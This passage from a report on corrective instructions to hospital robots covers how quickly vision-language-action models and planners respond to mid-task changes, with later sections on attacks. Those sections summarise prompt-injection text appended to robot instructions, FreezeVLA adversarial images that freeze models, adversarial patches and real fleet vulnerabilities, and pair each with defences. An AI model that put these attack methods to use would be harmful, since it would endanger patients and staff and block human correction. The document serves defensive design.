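Another option is to let the robot's software set interrupt conditions as it works. In *Tripwire* (2026), an AI agent writes a small program of these conditions along with each command. The robot checks them during the job, and if one is met, it stops and holds its position while the agent makes a new plan. This can catch events that no developer listed in advance, but only if the agent wrote a condition that covers them. Corrective instructions from staff need a way to reach the robot that doesn't depend on the agent's conditions.

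In *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026) present a method for deciding which of two users a robot should serve first. They assume that the robot can interrupt any task, but note that a real system would have to model which tasks it can interrupt and how to undo those it has begun.

How long a step may stay marked uninterruptible depends on the reason for the mark. Lifting a tray onto a shelf is uninterruptible for safety, because the tray could fall. If the lift normally takes 10 seconds, the developer might set a limit of 30. If the step exceeds that limit, the software should treat this as a fault, alert staff and start a prepared recovery action, such as lowering the tray. It shouldn't simply make the step interruptible, since the tray may still be in the air. CHIRP's steps have a mode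 but no duration, so an uninterruptible step could last a few seconds or an hour.

Other steps are uninterruptible only to save work. A robot that leaves a room halfway through disinfection wastes a few minutes but endangers nobody, as long as it records the room as unfinished. A routine delivery can reasonably wait until the room is done, but a correction should not have to. VDA's standard also has actions that a robot can't cancel, and a maker could use them either to prevent harm or to save work. If systems recorded why each step can't be interrupted, a correction could interrupt the steps that are protected only to save work and wait for those that are protected to prevent harm. For the disinfection robot, that could cut the longest wait for a correction from 6 minutes to a few seconds.

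## Do robots run by learned models take a new instruction mid-task?

Even if a job can be interrupted at any moment, a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model may respond late to a new instruction or not at all. The model computes movements in batches, so the instruction may have to wait for the next batch, usually for a second or so. More seriously, the model may continue the old task even after receiving the new instruction.

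### A queue of movements

A vision-language-action model usually computes future movements in short sequences called action chunks. In an example from *VLALagBench* (2026), the model computes 10 actions, the robot executes the first 5, and the next chunk replaces the rest. A chunk is in effect another queue, below the fleet manager's list and the robot's stored job. The model computes all the actions in a chunk from one set of camera images and one instruction, and a later instruction does not change them.

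*vla.cpp* (2026) presents software for running these models and reports timings for a real arm that picks up a cup and puts it in a basket. The arm executes a chunk of 25 actions in 1.25 seconds, at 20 actions per second, then stands still until the next chunk arrives. The round trip to the computer took between 0.11 and 3.65 seconds, depending on the computing set-up.

Suppose each request for a chunk includes the latest instruction. An instruction that arrives just before a request takes effect after one round trip. One that arrives just after a request takes effect after that round trip, the 1.25 seconds the arm needs to execute the resulting chunk, and a second round trip. If a round trip takes *L* seconds, the longest delay is 2*L* + 1.25 seconds.

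| | Fastest set-up | Slowest set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest wait | 0.1 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Average wait, if the instruction can arrive at any moment | 0.8 seconds | 6.1 seconds |
| Longest wait | 1.5 seconds | 8.6 seconds |
| Longest movement under the old instruction | 1.25 seconds | 1.25 seconds |

The last row is the same for both because the arm does not move while it waits for a chunk, so a slow computer delays the correction but doesn't make the arm travel further on the old instruction.

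The robot can respond sooner if it executes fewer actions from each chunk, but according to *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026), this requires more computing and more frequent transitions between chunks. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) describes another option, computing the next chunk in the background while the robot executes the current one. The robot then never has to stand still, but it can't change the actions it executes during the computation. According to *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026), committing to actions for longer gives the computer more time but delays the robot's response to anything new.

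*Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) shows that if a robot computes each chunk in the background, taking *d* steps, and executes *e* steps of each chunk, an action can be based on information up to *d* + *e* steps old. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) gives a computing time of 76 milliseconds for π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. That is about 4 steps at 50 steps per second. If the robot executes 25 steps of each chunk, a new instruction waits at most 29 steps, or about 0.6 seconds, before it can affect the robot's actions.

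The simplest way to handle corrections is to discard the rest of the chunk when a new instruction arrives and immediately compute a new one. The robot may pause briefly, but the wait drops to roughly the computing time. This would nearly solve the problem if the chunk were the only obstacle.

### When the words barely matter

LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks for testing robot arms. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, altered its tasks to find out what the models had learned. One instruction was to pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket. When they replaced this instruction with "xxx" or random letters, the robot made nearly the same movements and still went for the salad dressing. When they swapped the salad dressing for alphabet soup, it picked up the soup. When they removed the salad dressing and left nothing in its place, it grasped at the empty spot.

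The three models tested, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, all scored above 90% on the standard tasks. Their success rates fell to nearly zero in most cases when researchers moved the objects or changed the task.

The likely reason is that the standard test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes. If an arrangement of objects always comes with the same task, the model can work out what to do from the picture, and training does little to teach it the words. *LangForce* (2026) tested this by training a model without instructions. That model succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions.

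The instruction does have some effect when the picture doesn't show which task to do. *DeRail* (2026) tested five models, including π0 and π0.5, with every LIBERO instruction replaced by "remain still". The models nevertheless completed the original task in 19% to 60% of attempts on average. The rate was only 2% to 13% in one group of ten tasks, where the picture alone can't identify the task because all ten start from the same scene. Even there, the robots often did something recognisable as a different task instead of remaining still.

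A model can also respond to a word without connecting it to what the camera shows. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the model GR00T-N1.6 always chose the right object when the instruction gave its position, but only 5% of the time when it gave its colour, compared with 50% for guessing. The model had linked the word "red" to a downward movement, and made that movement wherever the red object was.

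A correction given mid-task is especially hard to follow. By then the image shows the robot's hand close to the object it was first told to pick up, and in the training data, a hand close to an object nearly always goes on to grasp it.

### Changing the task in mid-movement

Robots run by learned models may still fail to switch tasks when they receive a new instruction. In an example from *ReSteer* (2026), a robot on its way to close an oven is told to put a bowl in the sink. It may close the oven anyway, even though it can do both tasks separately. The paper links this to training data in which the paths for different tasks seldom overlap, so the model has few examples of leaving one path for another. Generating extra training data for these switches improved the response to new instructions by 11%.

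In *Causeway*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) traced where the instruction loses its effect. They gave three models the same camera image with either an old or a new instruction and compared the resulting movements. Early in the robot's approach to an object, the new instruction changed the movements a lot. Just before contact, it changed them 10 to 100 times less. The new words still changed the model's internal representation of the text, but they had little influence on the part that produces movements.

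They then switched instructions during or after a simulated task. The models almost always succeeded at the new task from its normal starting position, but after a switch the success rate was 26.0% for π0.5, 9.9% for GR00T N1.5 and 3.4% for a version of OpenVLA. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 42.9% of trials when the new instruction came during the approach and 14.3% when it came just before the grasp, with 35 trials of each. In the failures, the arm stalled or continued towards the old object.

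The action chunk does not explain these failures. In *DeRail*'s tests, the researchers discarded all leftover actions at the moment of the switch and cleared any stored context, yet success still fell sharply the later they gave the new instruction:

| Model | After 10 steps | After 15 steps | After 20 steps | After 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 22.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| π0 | 72.2% | 32.2% | 30.0% | 13.3% |
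| π0.5 | 90.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4% | 82.2% | 67.8% | 58.9% |

The researchers' videos run at 20 steps per second, so 25 steps is only 1.25 seconds into the task. The models differ widely, but even the best one tested failed about four out of ten times when the instruction changed at the latest point in the task. These robots had to change course mid-movement, unlike the robots in PIFR, which always finish their current step before switching.

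A robot that fails at a new task may still have stopped the old one. If a nurse tells a robot to leave a tray alone, an arm that stalls has done what the nurse wanted. But the models are also unreliable at stopping. *DeRail* further trained a model on the instruction "remain still" and then gave that instruction mid-task. The robot often kept going, for example when its gripper was already close to an object. A stop command should therefore not rely on the model that produces the movements. It's safer for separate software to block the model's actions from reaching the motors.

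### Steering the model away from the old task

*DeRail* also presents a remedy that needs no retraining. The software runs the model once with the new instruction and once with the old one, then exaggerates the difference:

final movement = new + *w* × (new − old)

Suppose a robot is reaching for a tray when a nurse asks for the cup next to it. Under the old instruction, the model would move the hand 3 mm towards the tray. Under the new one, it would move the hand 2 mm towards the tray and 1 mm towards the cup, which is still mostly the wrong way. With *w* = 0.6, the corrected movement is 1.4 mm towards the tray and 1.6 mm towards the cup.

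In one set of simulated switches, this raised π0's success rate from 6.7% to 35.4%. A fuller version, which also steers away from other tasks whose usual paths pass close to the hand, reached 45.4%. On a real arm, the fuller version raised successes from 22 to 52 in 80 trials. The method can do little when the two instructions produce almost the same movement, as sometimes happens near an object.

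Wang and colleagues' software instead brings the hand back to a position from which the model can begin the new task. It adjusts the model's internal activity so that the model itself produces the return movement. Average success in simulation rose to between 47% and 65%, and on the real arm the success rate for switches just before a grasp rose from 14.3% to 94.3%. While the hand is returning, each chunk takes about two and a half times as long to compute, or slightly more.

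This method and the fuller version of the one in *DeRail* both need recorded demonstrations of the new task, so they suit a switch between two familiar jobs better than a correction nobody anticipated, such as "not that one, it's hot".

### A second model that listens

Another approach is to let one model deal with the user while another moves the robot. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *VITA-E*, run two copies of the same model on a humanoid robot. The active copy works on the current job, and the standby copy processes anything new that the user says. What happens next depends on the request:

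- **A question:** the standby copy answers it while the arm keeps working.
- **A stop:** the standby copy produces a special marker. The surrounding software then ends the active copy's loop and sends a halt command to the robot.
- **A new job:** the standby copy halts the active one and takes over its role. The robot first returns to its initial pose by reversing its recorded movements.

Returning to the initial pose probably accounts for part of the system's success, because it avoids the mid-task positions in which other models fail. But it delays the new job and works only if the path back is still clear.

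On the real robot, stopping the job and interrupting the robot's speech both worked in all 30 trials. Switching to a new job worked in 28 of 30. The failures occurred because the model treated the new instruction as conversation and replied without changing the job.

These results are encouraging, but 30 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. The researchers measured whether the robot stopped, but not how quickly. Its spoken answers took 2.26 seconds on average. A spoken stop is a useful addition to an emergency stop button but could not replace one. Running two copies also takes more computing power than running one.

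In a separate test of the model's replies, it correctly reported that a task was complete in only 60% of cases. The robot stays in its action state until the model reports completion or someone interrupts, so a failure to report it could hold up every job queued behind that task.

### Spoken corrections in Hi Robot

Physical Intelligence's *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models. A high-level model takes images of the scene and the user's words as input and issues a short command, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", which a version of π0 carries out. The high-level model runs again every second, or immediately if the user speaks.

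If a user says "that's not trash" while the robot is clearing a table, the high-level model can connect the remark to the bowl in the robot's gripper and send π0 a command to put it down. After an interjection such as "leave it alone", the user can signal that the robot may return to its previous command. The user therefore decides whether the robot resumes, whereas in TypeGo this depends on who started the interruption.

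Hi Robot was tested on clearing tables, making sandwiches and picking up groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether each high-level command matched the user's request and the scene. Hi Robot's accuracy was on average more than 40% higher than that of a system with GPT-4o as the high-level model. π0 on its own did not react to live feedback.

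Hi Robot's success seems to depend on both a separate high-level model to interpret corrections and training on examples of them. When the researchers gave π0 the same additional training data but no high-level model, it often went back to clearing everything off the table. When they kept the high-level model but left out the artificial examples of user remarks, the system ignored corrections such as "this is not trash".

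Hi Robot's results don't necessarily conflict with the poor switching results for π0 in *DeRail*. Hi Robot's accuracy score mainly covers the high-level commands, and a correct command can still fail if the arm is about to grasp something else. Its version of π0 also trained on short skills of one to three seconds and on small corrective movements, which may have made it easier to redirect. Many of the test corrections, such as "leave the rest", affect which object the robot handles next, not the movement in progress.

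The same limit applies to other two-level systems. In *ExpressMM* (Pashangpour, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a new instruction makes the planner write a new list of actions, which replaces whatever remains of the old one. But π0.5, the model that carries out the actions, still has to start the new list from wherever the old task left the arm.

### Letting urgent requests use the processor first

Large models can also delay motor control if both run on the robot's own chip. A planning model can occupy the chip with one long computation while a control request waits, much as an urgent job waits while a robot finishes a 40-minute round.

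*Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides these computations into slices. The chip can switch to another request only at the end of a slice. By then it has written its results to memory, so it has no half-finished work to save.

In simulations of the chip, as with robots, splitting up long jobs helped urgent requests far more than speeding up the work. Motor control missed 74% of its deadlines when planning computations ran without interruption, 72% when faster memory was added, and none when the computations were split into slices. In the main test, the 99th-percentile response time fell by a factor of about 227, and responses met their 50-millisecond deadline.

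However, the urgent requests in this design are the regular updates that keep the motors under control, not instructions from people. The scheduler ranks motor control first, then computing the planner's next words, then choosing the robot's next phase, and finally reading new input. A spoken correction to the planner would presumably count as new input, so it could wait while the planner finishes writing the plan that the correction is meant to change. Developers who adopt this design should rank corrections higher and send stop commands directly to the control software.

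### What tests on web agents add

AI agents that carry out tasks on websites have a related problem. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built a test called InterruptBench from 165 web tasks, such as shopping or finding a route. The user interrupts after the agent has taken about 60% of the steps it would need for the original request. There are three kinds of interruption:

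- **Addition:** the user supplies a missing requirement.
- **Revision:** the user corrects a mistake in the request.
- **Retraction:** the user withdraws a detail.

Each update changes the correct result, so an agent that ignores it will normally fail. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the six language models tested, completing about 55% of the tasks with additions within 30 actions of the update, while Mistral Large 3 completed about 23%. Most successes came within the first 10 actions. All six models date from 2025, so current ones would probably score higher. Because the comparison runs never received the update, it is hard to tell how many failures came from the interruption and how many from the difficulty of the task.

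One failure closely resembles the hospital robot that accepts a ban on a ward and then resumes from an old list of rooms. An agent was using a website to compare walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it updated the form and had the website recalculate the route before answering. After a correction, a robot's software should likewise look for every stored route, room list and half-finished step that still depends on the old instruction.

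Robot researchers could also use this testing method by interrupting the robot at a set fraction of the job, giving it only updates that change the correct outcome, and measuring how much it does before it complies.

These scores are weak evidence about robots. A web page usually stays the same while the agent decides what to do, but a robot arm may keep moving, so a robot test should measure seconds and distance instead of the number of actions. A robot also can't undo a spilled drink the way a web agent can often retype a form. Web agents read the update as text before choosing their next action, so their main difficulty is applying it consistently, whereas in a vision-language-action model the new words may hardly affect the movement.

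InterruptBench also leaves out the corrections that matter most for safety. Its updates never invalidate the agent's progress, and none of its three kinds of update is an order to stop. A robot version would need orders to stop at once, undo a step, and stay away from something for the rest of the day.

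## How could an attacker use a job to hold or redirect a robot?

The delays described so far happen by accident, but someone could also cause them on purpose. A queue that serves a whole hospital has to accept requests from many people and programs, so an attacker may be able to keep a robot busy with just an ordinary staff account or a stolen password, without breaking into the robot itself.

The harm depends on what the attacker controls:

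| What the attacker controls | What can go wrong | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Which jobs enter the queue | One endless job, or a flood of small ones, takes all the robot's time | Accept jobs only from known senders, and limit each sender's total |
| A job's priority, or whether staff can cancel its steps | The job runs ahead of a correction, or a cancel has no effect | The server sets both |
| Text that a model reads | The model drops its task or disregards later instructions | Ordinary code, not the model, enforces the queue rules |
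| What the camera shows | The model freezes or makes the wrong movements | Separate software monitors progress and can move the robot |
| Messages that go straight to the robot | The attacker cancels jobs and substitutes others | The message server checks each sender's permissions |

### Endless jobs and floods of small ones

Anyone, even someone without an account, can prolong a Bear Robotics robot's patrol by leaving a plate on its tray. An Open-RMF user could set a shuttle job to a very large number of loops. A fleet manager can guard against such jobs by estimating each job's length before accepting it, refusing jobs that have no end, and asking a supervisor to approve very long ones. The estimate won't help if the robot gets stuck, so running jobs also need a time limit.

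A flood of small jobs would pass this check because each job looks normal. Under first-come-first-served, sixty 2-minute deliveries submitted together put two hours of work ahead of any later request to that robot. Spreading them over six robots cuts the wait to 20 minutes, but a program can just as easily submit 360 deliveries and bring the wait back to two hours. The limit therefore has to apply to everything one sender submits, so the server must know who the sender is.

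If the system allows preemption, a correction that outranks a flood of jobs still takes effect at the next interruption point. Open-RMF's direct jobs are an exception, since a flood of them would hold up even a high-priority correction that staff had dispatched. Because direct jobs in effect take priority over dispatched ones, operators should restrict who can send them as carefully as who can assign the top priority.

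An attacker can also hold up other robots with a single low-priority job that tells a robot to wait a long time inside a lift, because every other robot that needs the lift then has to wait too. The server should refuse jobs that end or pause in such places. Under priority inheritance, a robot that holds a lift could temporarily take on the priority of an urgent job waiting for it, but it should use that priority only to get out of the lift, not to continue its own work inside.

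### Who sets the priority?

If senders can set the priority of their own jobs, an attacker will choose the highest. The server should set it based on the sender's role and the kind of job. Suppose the hospital caps cleaners at priority 3, pharmacists at 5 and the nurse in charge of a ward at 9. A request for priority 9 from a cleaner's account would enter the queue at priority 3, and the server would record the attempt. Someone who stole a pharmacist's password could still disrupt routine work, but couldn't override a correction from the nurse in charge.

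These caps don't stop people from misusing the ranks they are allowed to use. The nurse in charge could still send every delivery at rank 9, which is a reason to reserve the top rank for corrections and a few kinds of emergency job.

The wording of a request can also raise its priority. In CIRRA, the household-robot software, emergencies preempt the plan, so presumably anyone can move a chore to the front by calling it an emergency. That may be acceptable in a home, but in a hospital the sender's role should limit how far wording can raise a job's priority.

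### Steps that falsely count as uncancellable

An attacker could try to make a job impossible to cancel. Under VDA's standard, a robot told to cancel a job drops the actions it hasn't started, so a long list of uncancellable actions would usually delay the cancel only until the running one ended. But a single uncancellable action that never ended would hold the robot until someone intervened by other means. VDA recommends, but does not require, that actions at a point on the route either end by themselves or come in pairs, such as one that switches warning lights on and another that switches them off.

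As with uninterruptible steps, the robot's developer should decide which actions can't be cancelled and for how long. If the robot's software ignores any such settings in the job itself, an attacker can still choose the longest uncancellable action the developer allows but can't create a longer one.

### Going around the fleet manager

All these checks take place in the fleet manager, and an attacker may be able to bypass it. Under VDA's standard, the fleet manager and the robots communicate through a message broker, a server that passes each message to the programs subscribed to its channel. The standard specifies no security measures and leaves protection to the broker's configuration. A hospital could therefore follow the standard correctly and still have a broker that accepts messages from anyone.

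An attacker with access to an open broker could cancel a robot's order and send a different one. The rule that normally protects a running job would then make the robot refuse the fleet manager's next order, and a cancel command that named the old order would fail. The fleet manager could recover by noticing the unfamiliar order number in the robot's reports and cancelling that order, but the attacker could repeat the attack.

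An attacker might also send false reports in the robot's name. A forged report with an empty list of remaining points would look like a successful cancellation, so staff might believe the robot had stopped while it was still heading to the ward.

The standard lists who publishes and who subscribes to each channel. The fleet manager sends orders and immediate commands, and the robot sends status reports. The suggested channel names also include the robot's serial number. Administrators can use this information to set permissions so that only the fleet manager's account can send orders and each robot can report only for itself.

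### Flaws in robots already on the market

In May 2026, the security researcher Andreas Makris published a report on Yarbo, a maker of robotic lawnmowers. An advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), reports that the phone app contained the same broker credentials for all users and robots. Anyone who extracted them could read data from the whole fleet, including serial numbers, and use a robot's serial number to send it commands.

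The broker on the robot itself was also open. It accepted anonymous connections, so any device on the same network could send control messages, according to *CVE-2026-7415* (2026), a notice from INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute.

Even if the shared credentials had been removed from the app, a single stolen personal account could have given access to the whole fleet because, as CISA pointed out, the server didn't check which robots each user had the right to command. A robot queue needs to check both who the sender is (authentication) and what that sender may do (authorisation). The authorisation check has to cover the particular robot as well as the type of command.

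Yarbo confirmed the core findings. It promised separate credentials for each robot, narrower channel permissions, stricter limits on control commands and logs of remote access. It later reported that the key improvements were in place. CISA knew of no public attacks that used these flaws, but the flaws could be exploited on real machines. TechRadar describes a live test for The Verge, a news site, in which an outsider took control of a 200-pound mower outside a family home in upstate New York.

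A flaw at Pudu Robotics, which makes delivery, cleaning and disinfection robots, is closer to the hospital example. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, 2025) reported that Pudu's server checked whether a request carried a valid access token but not whether the sender was allowed to control the robot. Anyone with a token could control robots on other people's premises, sending them anywhere and changing their settings. The post suggests that an attacker could also have cancelled a restaurant's jobs at its busiest hour or made a disinfection robot skip critical areas.

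This case is less well documented than Yarbo's. The main evidence is BobDaHacker's own account. It quotes a reply in which Pudu thanked the researcher and promised a patch, and it reports that the fix followed within two days. Red Hot Cyber's *Hackable restaurant robots could serve sushi… at the attacker's home* (2025) covers the same discovery. BobDaHacker later learned that the first emails had not reached the right people and withdrew the accusation that Pudu had ignored the reports.

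On Ghost Robotics' four-legged Vision 60, outsiders could interfere with the stop commands themselves. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's app:

- Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it and send play, pause, stop and emergency-stop commands without logging in.
- Someone with a modified app could join an operator's session unnoticed and partly interact with the robot.
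- An attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

The third flaw is the most serious for corrective instructions because it lets an attacker redirect the robot and block the correction. INCIBE listed no fix in its July 2026 notice.

Flaws in fleet software can also let users bypass its queue rules. MiR's *MSA-16* reports that in versions before 3.0.0, a logged-in user could run arbitrary commands on the operating system of a MiR robot or fleet server. That user could presumably edit the queue directly, whatever rank their role allowed. MiR's *MSA-15* (2025) describes a milder flaw in the same versions, which let users with few privileges create notes that only administrators should be able to create. The notes may matter little, but a similar missing check on a priority field would let a cleaner's account submit jobs at the top rank.

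Role-based ranks also depend on keeping attackers out of senior accounts. Rockwell Automation's *OTTO® Fleet Manager* (2026) reports that the company found weak protection of stored passwords in its own tests and has corrected the problem. Someone who copies a weakly protected password file may be able to work out the passwords and log in as a supervisor.

Sometimes people gain access to robots without hostile intent. *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (DeGeurin) describes an owner who only wanted to drive his own vacuum with a joystick. In a hospital, a legitimate program with the wrong robot number in it could do similar damage, and the same permission checks would stop it.

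### Text that displaces the task

Jobs often include free text, such as a note to leave a tray by the window. If a language model plans the robot's work, it may receive these notes and any later corrections as one continuous text. If an attacker wrote a note telling the model to disregard later instructions, the model would have to judge whether the note or a nurse's later correction had authority.

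It is safer for ordinary code to decide which job runs next, who may change it and when it ends. The model then reads the job text only to work out how to do the job. When staff cancel a job, the code ends it without consulting the model. A malicious note in the job text could still spoil that job, but it couldn't change the queue or keep the job running after staff cancel it. CIRRA limits what its language model can change. Those limits make CIRRA a poor tool for corrections, but here they would protect other people's jobs from a hostile request.

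Likewise, if the driving software enforces a ban on entering a ward, the ban holds even if a note in the job causes the model to request a trip there.

There is some evidence that added text can disrupt a vision-language-action model. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) added text to otherwise correct instructions for a version of OpenVLA trained further on the simulated LIBERO tasks. These attacks require no access to the model's internals, so anyone who can edit the job text could try them.

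| Added text | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| A directive after the instruction to ignore it and do something else | 71% |
| Random, code-like text after the instruction | 82% |
| Misleading text before the instruction | 41% |

In one example of the first kind, the model stopped doing the original task and made unstable or irrelevant movements. The added text displaced the task, but the robot didn't necessarily follow the instructions in the text. Yan and colleagues counted any failure to complete the original task as a successful attack, so their results are better evidence that a note can ruin a job than that it can redirect the robot.

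Yan and colleagues' results also don't show how many of these failures the text caused, because they include no failure rate for unaltered instructions and each attempt ended after at most 200 control steps, which may be too few for the longest tasks. The results are also hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' finding that OpenVLA made nearly the same movements when random letters replaced the whole instruction. The two studies may have used differently trained versions of the model, or long code-like text may disturb it more than a few letters do. Yan and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation and didn't include a later correction in any of them, so the tests don't show whether a note can make a robot ignore a correction.

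For many jobs, the simplest defence is to keep free text away from the model. A disinfection robot needs only a room number and a choice of routine, which the server can turn into a fixed instruction such as "disinfect room 4". Notes meant for people can appear on a screen without reaching the model.

### Images that freeze the model

An attacker may also be able to hold a robot by changing what its model receives from the camera. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, altered images so that a model would stop producing movements whatever instruction it received. The method works roughly as follows:

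1. A language model writes 20 different instructions for the scene in the image.
2. The software replaces words in each instruction with synonyms, keeping the changes that make the model less likely to freeze.
3. It then changes the image slightly so that the model becomes more likely to freeze under all 20 instructions at once.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, so that the image has to work against increasingly resistant instructions.

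No colour value in the image changes by more than 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, which would be hard for a person to notice. The researchers then tested each image with an instruction they had not used to make it. The table gives the share of images that froze the model, averaged over four sets of LIBERO tasks.

| Model | Random noise | Image tuned to one instruction | Image tuned to 20 instructions | Full FreezeVLA method |
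|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0.0% | 20.1% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 17.0% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| π0 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 49.1% | 59.8% |

The full method froze the models 76.2% of the time on average. Most of that comes from tuning the image to many instructions, and the search for resistant wording adds 2 to 11 percentage points. On SpatialVLA, the attack's success rate rose from almost zero when colour values could change by only 1 to more than 95% on average when they could change by 8.

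The attacker needs the model's complete internal parameters and a way to alter the image before it reaches the model. The parameters of all three models are public, but a company may have trained its own version further, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether an image made for one model works on another. They tested the attack only in simulation and didn't try any defences.

Placing an object in front of the camera would be easier than tampering with the image feed, but the evidence that this works also comes only from simulation. Yan and colleagues inserted small patterned patches into OpenVLA's images. The model failed every task when the patch appeared on the robot's arm, and 75% of tasks on average when it appeared as an object in the scene. Designing the patches again required full access to the model. A printed sticker would also have to work under changing light and from different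 angles, which these tests don't show.

If a freezing attack worked on a real robot, staff might take some time to notice, because a frozen robot looks much like one that is waiting or has finished. If the surrounding software treats the lack of movement as completion, it could log the job as done. Otherwise, the job never ends and everything behind it in the queue has to wait.

Freezing also prevents the robot from following instructions that require movement, such as putting down a tray or moving away from a patient. An instruction to stop makes no difference because the arm is already still. The robot therefore needs separate software that detects when a running job has stopped making progress, alerts staff and can move the arm without the model.

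The separate software might even end the attack by moving the arm slightly, unless the attacker can keep producing new images as the camera's view changes. Wang and colleagues note that attacks which cause wrong movements often stop working because they shift the camera's view, whereas a frozen robot keeps the same view.

### Who may cancel a job?

An attacker can also disrupt a fleet by cancelling everyone else's jobs, so the server needs to check who sent each cancel request. But the right to cancel jobs should be separate from the right to submit them. A nurse should be able to cancel any job on the ward, including jobs from other departments, without being able to send robots to the pharmacy. A supplier's ordering program should be able to submit deliveries and cancel its own, but not cancel the disinfection round.

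VDA's separate channel for immediate commands helps a little, because a broker can control access to it separately from the channel for orders. But it also carries commands to pause and resume the robot, so access to it is too broad a permission for someone who only needs to cancel orders. The fleet manager therefore has to control who can send each command.

Strict checks could prevent staff from cancelling a job if they forget a password or the login server fails. An unnecessary cancellation usually just delays a delivery, but a refused one could leave a robot driving towards someone. It therefore seems reasonable to require weaker checks for cancelling a job than for adding one, especially for someone standing at the robot's control panel, and to record who cancelled what. The emergency stop button should need no login, because ISO requires that a single human action be enough to trigger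 it. Someone could press it maliciously, but they would have to be within reach of it.

Restarting the robot calls for a stronger check than stopping it. TechSpot reports that the attacker in the Yarbo case could restart a machine even after its owner had activated the emergency shutdown. The deliberate reset that ISO requires should therefore not depend on software reachable over the network. This matters most when an attacker has full control of a machine, as in the exploit that IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes. Such an attacker can ignore the queue, the ranks and every cancel command, but can't release a stop that only a person at the robot can reset.

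## What limits keep one job from monopolising a robot?

Even without an attacker, a job can monopolise a robot if it is very long, gets stuck, or arrives with a hundred others from the same sender. Shared computers have the same problem, and much of the best-documented software for limiting it runs on them. Slurm and LSF, which schedule jobs on computer clusters, and the Linux operating system all have ways to keep one user from taking all the processor time. Most of these methods would also work for robots, but a robot can't always stop a job as safely as a processor, which can drop a calculation at almost any moment, because the robot may be holding something, such as a tray.

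### A maximum job length

Slurm's administrators can set a maximum running time. According to SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, Slurm then refuses any longer job when the user submits it. Mississippi State University's *QoS Levels and Limits* lists a 48-hour limit and priority 20 for ordinary jobs, and a 30-minute limit and priority 30 for debugging jobs. Only users with approval can use the class that has no time limit and priority 50. A hospital could likewise give its robots' short deliveries slightly higher priority than long ones.

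Jobs also need a limit on how long they can run, in case the robot gets stuck. In the earlier example, where one routine job in a hundred held the robot for 8 hours, ending any job that reached 60 minutes would cut the average wait of an urgent job from 33.6 minutes to 14.0. If the other jobs had interruption points every 2 minutes, the same limit would cut the wait from 20.6 minutes to about 1. Both reductions assume that ending the job frees the robot, which isn't true if a wheel has jammed.

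Ending a job at its limit can also do harm. Slurm can kill a job that uses up its allowance, which on a cluster wastes a calculation but on a robot could leave a tray in mid-air. Slurm has two settings that would help:

- **Grace time** gives a job a short extension when a more urgent one displaces it. The default is zero, but a robot would need long enough to put down its load.
- **Safe mode** starts a job only if the remaining allowance covers the whole of it, and then doesn't kill it for exceeding the allowance. A 10-minute delivery would not start with 4 minutes left. This protects the load, but a robot would need a separate limit for jobs that run past their estimate.

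Loops within a job need their own limits. Boston Dynamics' *Mission Service* describes how programmers build jobs for Spot. A "Repeat" step runs part of the job a set number of times, while a "Retry" step runs it until it succeeds, so it may run indefinitely. In one example, Spot walks between two places ten times while the software keeps checking the battery. If the charge falls to 20% or less, Spot abandons the walk, goes home and powers off. With only a battery check, a failing job could run until the robot needed charging, but a programmer could presumably add a similar check on elapsed time.

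### Progress timeouts

A 60-minute limit is slow to catch a robot that gets stuck in the second minute. A progress timeout ends or flags a job that has stopped advancing, so it reacts sooner. Nav2, the main navigation software for ROS 2, has one for driving. In an example from Nav2's *Controller Server*, the robot must move at least 0.5 metres every 10 seconds.

A robot moving at only 0.05 metres per second would just pass this check, but would take 33 minutes to cover a 100-metre corridor. The check also measures movement rather than distance from the goal, so a robot that drives back and forth in front of a closed door would probably pass too. A variant, Nav2's *PoseProgressChecker*, also counts a turn of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) as progress. This prevents false alarms when a robot has to turn on the spot, but a robot that spins endlessly would never trigger the timeout.

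A short timeout also stops robots that only need to wait. If a porter takes 15 seconds to get a bed through a doorway, a 10-second timeout ends the drive. For a hospital, 60 seconds seems more sensible, since an extra 50 seconds hardly matters compared with a robot being stuck for hours.

The timeout ends only the drive, so a program with a "Retry" step could restart the drive after each timeout and occupy the robot for hours. The program therefore needs a limit on attempts, such as three, after which the whole job fails and staff get an alert.

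Disinfection needs a different measure because the robot is supposed to stand still. If a room takes 6 minutes, the fleet manager could raise an alert when 10 minutes pass without a finished room. This depends on accurate reports, so it would miss a fault that makes the robot record unfinished rooms as done.

### Quotas and taking turns

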